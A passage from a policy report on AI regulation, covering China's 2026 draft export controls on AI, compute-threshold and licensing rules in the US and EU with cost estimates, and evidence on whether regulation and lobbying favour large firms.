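Webster also suggests that outsiders may be asking the wrong question. They expected a crackdown because of a theory about how Chinese leaders think, and when none came, they tried to explain its absence instead of doubting the theory. Companies may matter more than the state here. Alibaba kept the strongest version of its Qwen 3.6 series closed, probably to sell cloud services, then resumed releasing weights for its top models with Qwen 3.8.

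The commercial and diplomatic benefits seem to be the best-supported explanation, since they account for why Beijing praises the releases as well as permitting them. Beijing's confidence in its control at home explains why it sees little risk in them. Neither reason depends on a commitment to openness, so the policy could change as soon as the risks did.

### The export draft of October 2026

Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Trivium China, a research firm, thought Beijing was trying to balance the competitiveness of its models against security risk. Washington was also debating whether to restrict Chinese models.

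On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's export control list. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) shows that the list has two parts, one for technologies that nobody may export and a longer one for technologies that may be exported under restrictions the list does not explain. The draft adds 14 technologies to the first part and 26 to the second, and 23 of these 40 concern AI.

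| Treatment in the draft | What falls under it |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data; AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work; generation of malicious code |
| Restricted | Other listed AI technologies, including the discovery of software vulnerabilities; simpler licensing for open-source exports and for Chinese companies running their own computing centres abroad |
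| Not covered | Use through websites, apps and programming interfaces; technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers |

*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, describes the prohibited models and agents. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) describes the two cyber items, and *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, describes the exemptions. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that the controls were partly meant to stop misuse, such as systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. It called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on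 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

The security reason is believable, because models that find and exploit software flaws had alarmed many governments that year. The rest of the list also fits a simpler motive, which is to keep China's lead in technology. The previous revision, in July 2025, added battery-making technologies in which China leads, and this one includes solar power. Leaving online access unrestricted serves both purposes, because a foreign customer who uses a model through a website pays a Chinese company, which can monitor the use and cut it off. Once a customer has downloaded the weights, Beijing can no longer control how they are used.

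The exemption covers only what is already public, so it does not protect an open-weight developer's new model before release. Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the draft, before consultation closed on 15 November. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. People abroad had already been using DeepSeek for almost two years, but a developer now went to the ministry before publishing.

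The procedure resembles the American rule of January 2000, which let people post encryption code if they notified the government, except that the Chinese ministry may then require a licence. Its effect on open releases will depend on how officials apply the item on vulnerability discovery, because any strong coding model can find some flaws in software. Open releases can continue much as before if officials apply the item only to specialised hacking tools, but applying it to general models would let them stop nearly any advanced release without changing the list.

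## Compute thresholds and licensing proposals for AI, 2023 to 2025

China's regulator tests a chatbot's answers before the public can use it. American and European lawmakers focused more on which models were powerful enough to need supervision. Most of their rules rely on training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Officials have far less room to interpret a number than a phrase such as "core socialist values", but someone still has to choose the number, and progress in AI soon makes any threshold look outdated.

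### The licensing debate of 2023

On 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, a Senate subcommittee questioned the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Senator Josh Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. According to the hearing's *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Altman asked for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself onto other machines.

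Senator Jon Ossoff asked which AI models should need a licence. Altman thought a threshold of training compute would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone create a new biological agent. He wanted to spare start-ups, researchers and open-source developers, and said he was more concerned with future systems than with those of 2023. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted existing agencies to regulate risky uses of AI instead.

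OpenAI was ahead of its rivals and stood to gain if every later developer had to apply for permission. Senator Cory Booker asked Altman whether concentration in the industry was dangerous. Altman saw some danger, but said a few leading developers would be easier to watch. Roger L'Estrange had wanted few printers in Restoration London for the same reason. Licensing also had supporters with no stake in OpenAI's success. The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, joined the youth group Encode Justice in backing a federal licensing regime similar to one that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal had proposed. This looks like Yandle's coalition of moral campaigners and interested firms, although the pause would have hurt OpenAI.

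Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023. By "frontier AI" they meant highly capable general-purpose models that might be able to do severe harm. They argued that such models can acquire dangerous abilities unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that copies can spread quickly. They therefore considered two kinds of licence. A licence to release a model would work like the approval of a new drug. A licence to develop one would address theft before release and the risks of a company using its own model internally. American law already requires special permission to fly experimental aircraft and to hold certain dangerous pathogens.

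Anderljung and colleagues thought licences were justified only for the most dangerous activities, and that imposing them on the models of 2023 might be excessive. Seven of the 24 listed contributors had an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, but the paper acknowledges that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse it, and that regulators who depend on industry for expertise could be captured. It suggests subsidies for small developers and a waiting period before former regulators take jobs with the companies they regulated, but leaves open who would check the regulator.

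The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had already argued against licensing in June, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They wrote that malicious developers would ignore the rule, and that catching them would require ever more surveillance of data centres as training became cheaper. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open models, could be trained for less than $1 million. Licensing would gain "a few years" at most, they argued, and a handful of companies would control the market in the meantime. They called the lobbying for licences regulatory capture. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the same charge in 2026 against legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive.

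In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard warned that licensing could concentrate power. Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, had commented on a draft of *Frontier AI Regulation*. He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, just as nobody can make a pen or a computer safe for every use. A regulator could therefore prevent misuse only by keeping the full model inside a few companies and giving everyone else a restricted service. If AI became as powerful as the advocates of licensing feared, he argued, those companies would be more powerful than any state, and everyone else would have a strong motive to steal the model. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and to require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

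The objections that a licence can't be enforced and that it would keep newcomers out are in tension, but both can be partly right, because a licence binds only companies that obey the law. The prediction that a licence would gain only a few years has held up well. In December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4 appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that matched it on standard tests using about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. The value of such a delay depends on how people use it. In 1996, the National Research Council wanted to keep some encryption controls to give agencies time to adapt.

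Howard's claim that developing a model cannot in itself be harmful is his weakest, because thieves can steal a model before release and its developer can use it internally. His concern about unequal access is stronger, and advocates of licensing had no detailed answer to it.

Congress did not pass a licensing law. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that a single AI regulator would overlap with existing agencies, and recommended incident reports and outside audits so that government could learn about the risks without greatly expanding its staff. The laws that followed mostly require companies to report rather than ask permission.

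### How to calculate training compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

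training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The same calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the figure Meta reported.

The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters but 6 × 10^25 with all of them, which would wrongly put the model above the European threshold of 10^25.

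Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes a second method, which needs only hardware records. It multiplies the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the run achieved. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a top speed of about 989 trillion FLOP a second. Dividing 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by those chip-hours gives 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP a second per chip, or 35 per cent of the top speed. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines whose annex on estimating compute includes a hardware-based method.

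### What the thresholds cost in dollars

A well-run H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes 6.9 million GPU-hours, which cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. Reaching 10^26 FLOP costs ten times as much.

Nvidia's newer B200 has a top speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP a second in the same 16-bit arithmetic, or 9 × 10^14 at 40 per cent of that speed. Rents in 2026 varied by contract, so the last column of the table assumes $4 an hour.

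| Training compute | Legal significance | H100 at $2 an hour | B200 at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guide to what counts as a general-purpose model | $139,000 | $123,000 |
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | EU fallback line for modifying the most capable models | $4.6 million | $4.1 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk | $13.9 million | $12.3 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | Threshold in most American rules | $139 million | $123 million |

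The newer chip is more than twice as fast but rents for twice as much, so it saves little. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $93 million at a rent of $3 an hour and $154 million at $5. Developers who train in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek did for much of V3, can roughly halve these costs. The estimates leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, which can cost far more than the final training run.

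### Six rules compared

| Rule | Who it covered | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, security and the results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Documentation and a copyright policy; above 10^25, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | In force, with fines since 2 August 2026 |
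| California SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million to train | Write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| US diffusion rule (January 2025) | Holders of unpublished weights of models above 10^26 FLOP | Get a licence to export the weights, with exceptions for close allies | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 without enforcing it |
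| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish safety information and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days; the largest also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

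Only the diffusion rule required official permission, and only for exports. It exempted any model whose weights the developer had published, so it could not have stopped an open release. Another exemption covered closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, because a foreign buyer would have no reason to steal them. This exemption covered more closed models each time the best open-weight model improved.

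The European rule is the most detailed. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is not among the most capable, but if the Commission rejects this argument, the duties apply from the day the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Developers who publish a model under a free and open licence are excused from some paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

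The Commission uses a separate, lower threshold to help decide which models count as general-purpose. Its consultation paper suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). At the H100 prices above, that would have included training runs costing $14,000. The final guidelines raised the threshold to 10^23 FLOP and applied it only to models that generate language, or images or video from text.

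Companies that adapt someone else's model become responsible for it as providers if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If they cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported, while the guidelines were in draft, that the EU's AI Office knew of no modification large enough to reach the higher threshold.

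At the H100 prices above, someone could spend about $17 million retraining Llama 3.1 without becoming its provider under the one-third rule. With DeepSeek-V3, the same person would become a provider after spending about $1.5 million, because V3 took less than a tenth of the compute to train. The rule is generous to small firms that fine-tune models, but it measures how much compute a modifier has added relative to the original, which is a poor guide to whether the resulting model is dangerous.

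On the five questions, these rules do better than the old encryption controls because their thresholds are public and they don't apply to most small developers. But the EU Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover the state's own most dangerous uses. A European developer must first make its case to the Commission, which enforces the rules, and can go to court afterwards. None of the three laws that survived has an expiry date.

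### Why lawmakers added cost and revenue tests

Compute gets cheaper and companies buy more of it, so a threshold fixed in FLOP covers more developers each year. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. The first model it estimates at more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Critics of SB 1047 feared that universities and start-ups would eventually fall under a law intended for the largest companies.

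California's legislators responded by adding the $100 million cost test, which adjusts automatically but only upwards. At $139 million for 10^26 FLOP, the FLOP test is harder to meet than the cost test. If the price of compute halved, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million and fall outside the law, and a developer would have to use about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to fall inside it. As compute became cheaper, the cost test would therefore exempt larger training runs, while better algorithms made the exempt models more capable.

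California's SB 53 places heavier duties on developers with $500 million in revenue, because companies of that size can afford lawyers and safety staff. Smaller developers that use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model have lighter duties. New York's legislature first set its threshold at $100 million in total compute spending, then changed it to match California's revenue figure. A revenue test protects newcomers better than any fee reduction would, but it can miss a laboratory with billions in investment and no product to sell.

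Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would cover such a laboratory by regulating companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or compute, whatever models they make. They base the proposal on financial regulation, which supervises firms because products change too fast for a rule about each one. Regulating companies would also cover risks unrelated to a particular model, such as an employee sabotaging internal safety systems. Spending indicates who is trying to build a dangerous model, but a spending threshold would miss a company that succeeded for little money.

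### The case for and against compute thresholds

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends training compute as a first filter for regulation. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and so can do more harm. A company can estimate compute before training starts, when it cannot yet test the model's capabilities, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the amount without seeing trade secrets. Training costs rise with compute, so the burden falls on developers who can pay. Companies cannot easily evade the threshold, because using less compute generally produces a weaker model.

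Heim and Koessler call compute a "crude proxy" for capability and a cruder one for risk. They would use a compute threshold to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, and would let the test results determine most of the safeguards. Few people on either side of the debate think a FLOP count is enough to judge whether a model is safe to release.

The main critic was Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere and a contributor to *Frontier AI Regulation*. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often overtake larger ones, as when Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed the older Falcon with 180 billion. Hooker also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale,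 and so saw no scientific basis for using 10^25 and 10^26 as danger lines. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, writing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for and how existing rules use them. This fairly answers the complaint that compute measures risk badly, because a threshold used as a filter may let some harmless models through for testing. It answers the complaint about small models less well, because a dangerous model that the filter misses is never tested. Heim and Koessler accepted this and suggested that other laws should deal with specialised models, while Hooker preferred thresholds that move with each year's releases and an index that combines compute with other measures.

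### What wears thresholds down

Algorithms improve, so developers need less compute each year for the same result. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If that rate had continued from October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a result that then took 10^26 FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10^24 by December 2026. That is less than half the European threshold and would cost about $5 million on H100s. If compute needs halved only every fourteen months, the same result would take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

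The price of using a model has fallen even faster. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Ben Cottier and colleagues reported that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. The fastest declines were recent and may not last, and some reflect competition between sellers. A threshold based on training compute would not account for any of these declines.

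Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, gets round thresholds more directly. In January 2025, DeepSeek released several smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its R1 reasoning model. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training a 70-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Including the compute R1 used to write them, the total would be about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost less than $3,000 on H100s. The smaller model was weaker than R1 and started from a Llama model that had already been trained on trillions of tokens, but the final, cheapest step added the reasoning ability. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to address this by covering models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million, far more than DeepSeek's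 would have cost by this estimate.

Models also improve when they do more computation at the time of use. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers and does better with more time. The smaller o1-mini beat many much larger models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) reply that training compute still matters, because a model with more of it usually does better when both get the same time to think. Compute can therefore rank models fairly well, even though no fixed number marks where they become dangerous.

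Training compute has also become harder to count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, because later stages usually added about 1 per cent. The EU Act counts later stages too, which has proved the better choice. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates that these stages add 10 to 20 per cent for models like o1. They also ask whether a developer should count the compute used to generate artificial training data, a run that crashed and restarted, or an experiment that added nothing. Companies near a threshold would have a reason to pick the method that keeps them under it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines ways to gain capability without crossing a threshold, such as fine-tuning or reusing an existing model, but still favours thresholds because they identify possible risks early and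 easily.

Regular updating would deal with some of this, and Arnold and Bernardo consider it perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. But it also gives officials back some of the discretion that a fixed number takes away. An agency that can lower a threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 can bring hundreds of new developers under its control without a vote. Arnold and Bernardo suggest writing the purpose of the law into the threshold, so that an agency may extend it only to the most advanced models in some field or to those that substantially increase a named risk. They would also set fixed dates for reviews and require public comment, which the State Department did not have to seek when it changed the conditions for exporting 40-bit encryption.

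## Whether rules and lobbying protect large firms: evidence from 2018 to 2025

Legislators in California and New York put revenue tests into their AI laws because they expected safety rules to burden small companies more than large ones. These laws are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on competition. The best evidence on whether rules protect large firms comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has limited how organisations collect and share personal data since May 2018. There is less evidence about AI, and most of it concerns who lobbies and what they want.

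### How a compliance cost changes competition

A rule that costs every company the same amount is a bigger burden for small ones, but it may also make customers more willing to buy. Suppose a rule costs each company €400,000, sales rise by 5 per cent and each firm keeps 40 cents of every extra euro. A small firm with sales of €10 million and a profit of €1 million earns an extra €200,000 but spends €400,000, so its profit falls by 20 per cent. A firm a hundred times larger earns an extra €20 million for the same €400,000, and its profit rises by almost 20 per cent. The rule may make the public safer and the industry richer, but it also widens the gap between the two firms.

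Rules can also help newcomers by giving customers a reason to trust them. A hygiene certificate does more for an unknown restaurant than for one that has been full for years. If the rule raised the small firm's sales by 20 per cent, its profit would rise to €1.4 million despite the cost. So we can't tell from arithmetic alone whether a rule favours large firms.

### Websites after the GDPR

Most websites load services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video from outside companies, called vendors. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be visiting from France. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. It is close to 0 when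 a market has many tiny firms and 10,000 when it has only one.

| | Just before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Advertising vendors per site | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Concentration, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | 348 | 436 | 367 |

Websites cut their vendors by 15 per cent within a week of the GDPR taking effect, and concentration rose by 17 per cent because they mostly dropped the smaller ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9 per cent of the time. Excluding Google and Facebook, concentration fell slightly. Both companies lost customers, and the share of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78 to 72 per cent, but they gained market share because their rivals lost more.

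The websites themselves chose the large vendors, perhaps because these had better products or looked safer if a regulator investigated. Economists had expected large vendors' advantage to come from users, who might consent to a famous company and refuse an unknown one, but concentration rose by about as much on sites without a consent pop-up as on sites with one.

By the end of the year the overall effect had gone, and only advertising was still more concentrated than before, by about 6 per cent. Johnson and colleagues trust their first-week figures most, because vendor use had already been growing and they had no control group. The GDPR had changed how sites behaved all over the world. Websites may also have gone back to their old vendors because regulators fined nobody in this industry until December 2020. Vendor use fell and concentration rose again when the industry revised its consent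 standard in autumn 2020 and when the French regulator set a deadline in spring 2021, which supports that explanation.

### Apps that never appeared

Evidence about newcomers comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps available fell by about a third during 2018, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47 per cent.

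The apps that left had few users and accounted for about 3 per cent of usage. The missing new apps mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, nearly as much as the total number of new apps. This suggests that developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, since otherwise the higher cost would have deterred only those that would fail. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, before counting any gain in privacy. Privacy did improve somewhat, as the share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, fell from about 50 per cent to about 44 per cent.

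It is harder to show that the GDPR caused all this. In the following year 42 per cent of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did between 38 and 50 per cent of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU, including Japan and India. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the regulation affected developers everywhere, but the figures would look the same if something else had been removing apps.

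A likely cause of the exits, according to a 2022 critique from the University of Oxford, is that Google had begun removing old and low-quality apps. Almost 117,000 disappeared on a single day in March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no comparable drop. The exits are therefore weak evidence of the GDPR's effect. The fall in new apps is better evidence, because Janßen and colleagues found that arrivals also halved at Apple, which Google's removals can't explain. Even there, arrivals began falling before May 2018, either because developers were preparing for the law or because the market was already crowded.

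Company accounts show a similar pattern to the website study. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, found that profits fell by 8 per cent at firms exposed to the GDPR and by almost twice as much at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *New Federal Trade Commission regulations could protect big business*, quotes a study in which recorded revenue fell by 17.4 per cent at smaller online shops and 8.9 per cent at larger ones. Some of the missing revenue may have been earned but not recorded, since shops can't track customers who refuse consent. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviewed the field and concluded that most, but not all, studies find harm to firms, alongside some measurable improvements in privacy.

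The harm to small firms therefore looks real, but its size is uncertain and in the website market most of it was brief.

### Forecasts for the EU AI Act

The only figures for the EU AI Act are forecasts, and the best-known ones date from 2021, when the law was a draft. A study for the European Commission, by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, estimated that a company would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up a quality-management system and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Such a system consists of documented procedures for design, testing and record-keeping.

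The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation has technology companies among its donors, estimated that the rules would cost a small business with a high-risk AI system up to €400,000 and the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS objected that the €31 billion estimate applied the costs far too widely. The heavy obligations cover only high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and many companies that sell regulated products already have a quality-management system.

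The two sides agreed that the cost is largely fixed but disagreed about how many companies would pay it. Neither forecast covers the duties on general-purpose models, which the EU added later.

### What AI companies lobby for

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes fast, officials know less than the companies and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI fits this description well. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts early in 2024 to find out how companies use their position. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, but did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

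| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that regulation would hand victory to China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs or lending them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data, publicising good uses |
| Status | 7 | Presenting engineers who build AI as the only real experts |
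| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Only four experts thought donations and gifts were important at the time. The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed any law. Wei and colleagues also did not choose the experts at random.

Most of the experts worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none, which is the opposite of the entry barriers in Stigler's theory. Only three discussed effects on competition. One thought AI companies were not yet trying to build legal barriers because they had little commercial success to protect, and another thought such barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The first reason has weakened since 2024 because the leading companies now have large revenues. A former congressional staffer said a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that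 rivals must pay to adopt them.

Newspaper coverage shows a similar pattern. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, examined 100 news stories about the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the paper found 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture, and the dominant arguments were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape. Journalists write more about conflict than about quiet agreement, so this method would probably miss a company that helped draft a rule it liked.

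OpenAI and Anthropic have quickly increased their spending on lobbying. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* summarises a Financial Times report on federal disclosures for the first half of 2026. OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly double its spending a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple, which implies that each spent a little over $1 million in the first half of 2025. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company.

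Election contributions are much larger than these sums. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Some of these groups can spend without limit, and others don't have to name their donors.

The donors did not all want the same thing, so the totals are a poor guide to their aims. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are among the donors, promised in 2023 to support candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation. Anthropic, also a donor, has supported some AI safety laws.

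### Rules that work against large firms

Some rules apply only to the largest companies. The EU's Digital Markets Act covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and either €7.5 billion in yearly turnover there or a market value of €75 billion. Its requirements include letting app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the act. In Britain, regulators required the nine largest banks to let customers share their account data with rival services from January 2018, and by 2025 more than ten million people and businesses were using the system. The EU and California AI laws protect small developers more simply, by setting thresholds that exempt most of them from the heavier duties.

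Large companies also fight rules that would spare their small rivals. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for a licensing agency fifteen months earlier, and SB 1047 required much less than a licence. Whatever his motive in 2023, OpenAI opposed the bill most like his proposal among those that nearly became law.

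*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for legal barriers against competitors in recent decades, though it accepts that they have often turned existing rules to their advantage. It expects more pressure from other incumbents, such as lawyers, universities, hospitals and media companies, whose income AI threatens and who could ask a central regulator to keep AI out of their fields. The history of printing suggests that this concern is worth taking seriously, since it was booksellers who asked for limits on presses.

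### Telling capture from a side effect

Wei and colleagues count a rule as captured only if industry influence made it go against the public interest. By this definition, the GDPR's effect on advertising vendors is not capture, even though it helped Google. Technology companies lobbied to weaken the regulation while the EU was drafting it, so a company's gain from a rule is poor evidence that the company wanted it.

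A rule's drafting history is better evidence of industry influence. In 1586 the Star Chamber gave London's patent holders most of what they had petitioned for seven weeks earlier. Similar evidence today would be a clause that matches a company's draft, or a mandatory standard that copies one laboratory's internal procedure when others would work as well.

A company's position on exemptions is also evidence of its motives for supporting a rule. A firm that sincerely fears a danger should accept an exemption for competitors too small to cause it. If it opposes the exemption, it needs to explain what harm those competitors could do. Sometimes it will have a good answer, since a cheap model can be dangerous too, but outsiders can check that answer.

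In May 2025 the European Commission proposed to free organisations with fewer than 750 employees from the GDPR's record-keeping duty unless their use of data was high-risk. This is some evidence that the rule was not written to protect large firms, since officials with that aim would have little reason to relax it for smaller ones. The proposal came seven years after the GDPR took effect, but the delay alone does not show an intent to protect large firms, because reopening any European law takes a long time.

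Accusing a firm of regulatory capture can also be a form of lobbying. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of the companies and investors making this accusation are sincere, because a firm that wants no regulation gains by discrediting firms that support some. Critics accused Anthropic of capture in 2026. The drafts and exemptions of the bills it supported are better evidence of whether they were right than either side's motives.

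## US government control over the release of AI models, April to December 2026

At the start of 2026, no American law required a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had each waited for the government's agreement before opening a new model to the public. Officials had brought this about by combining an executive order, a 2018 export-control statute and private requests to the companies, without Congress changing the law.

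The government was responding to AI's growing skill at hacking. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to sell it openly. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Defense One (2026) reports that the programme grew to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In June Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but found that its practical advantage in discovering them was unclear.

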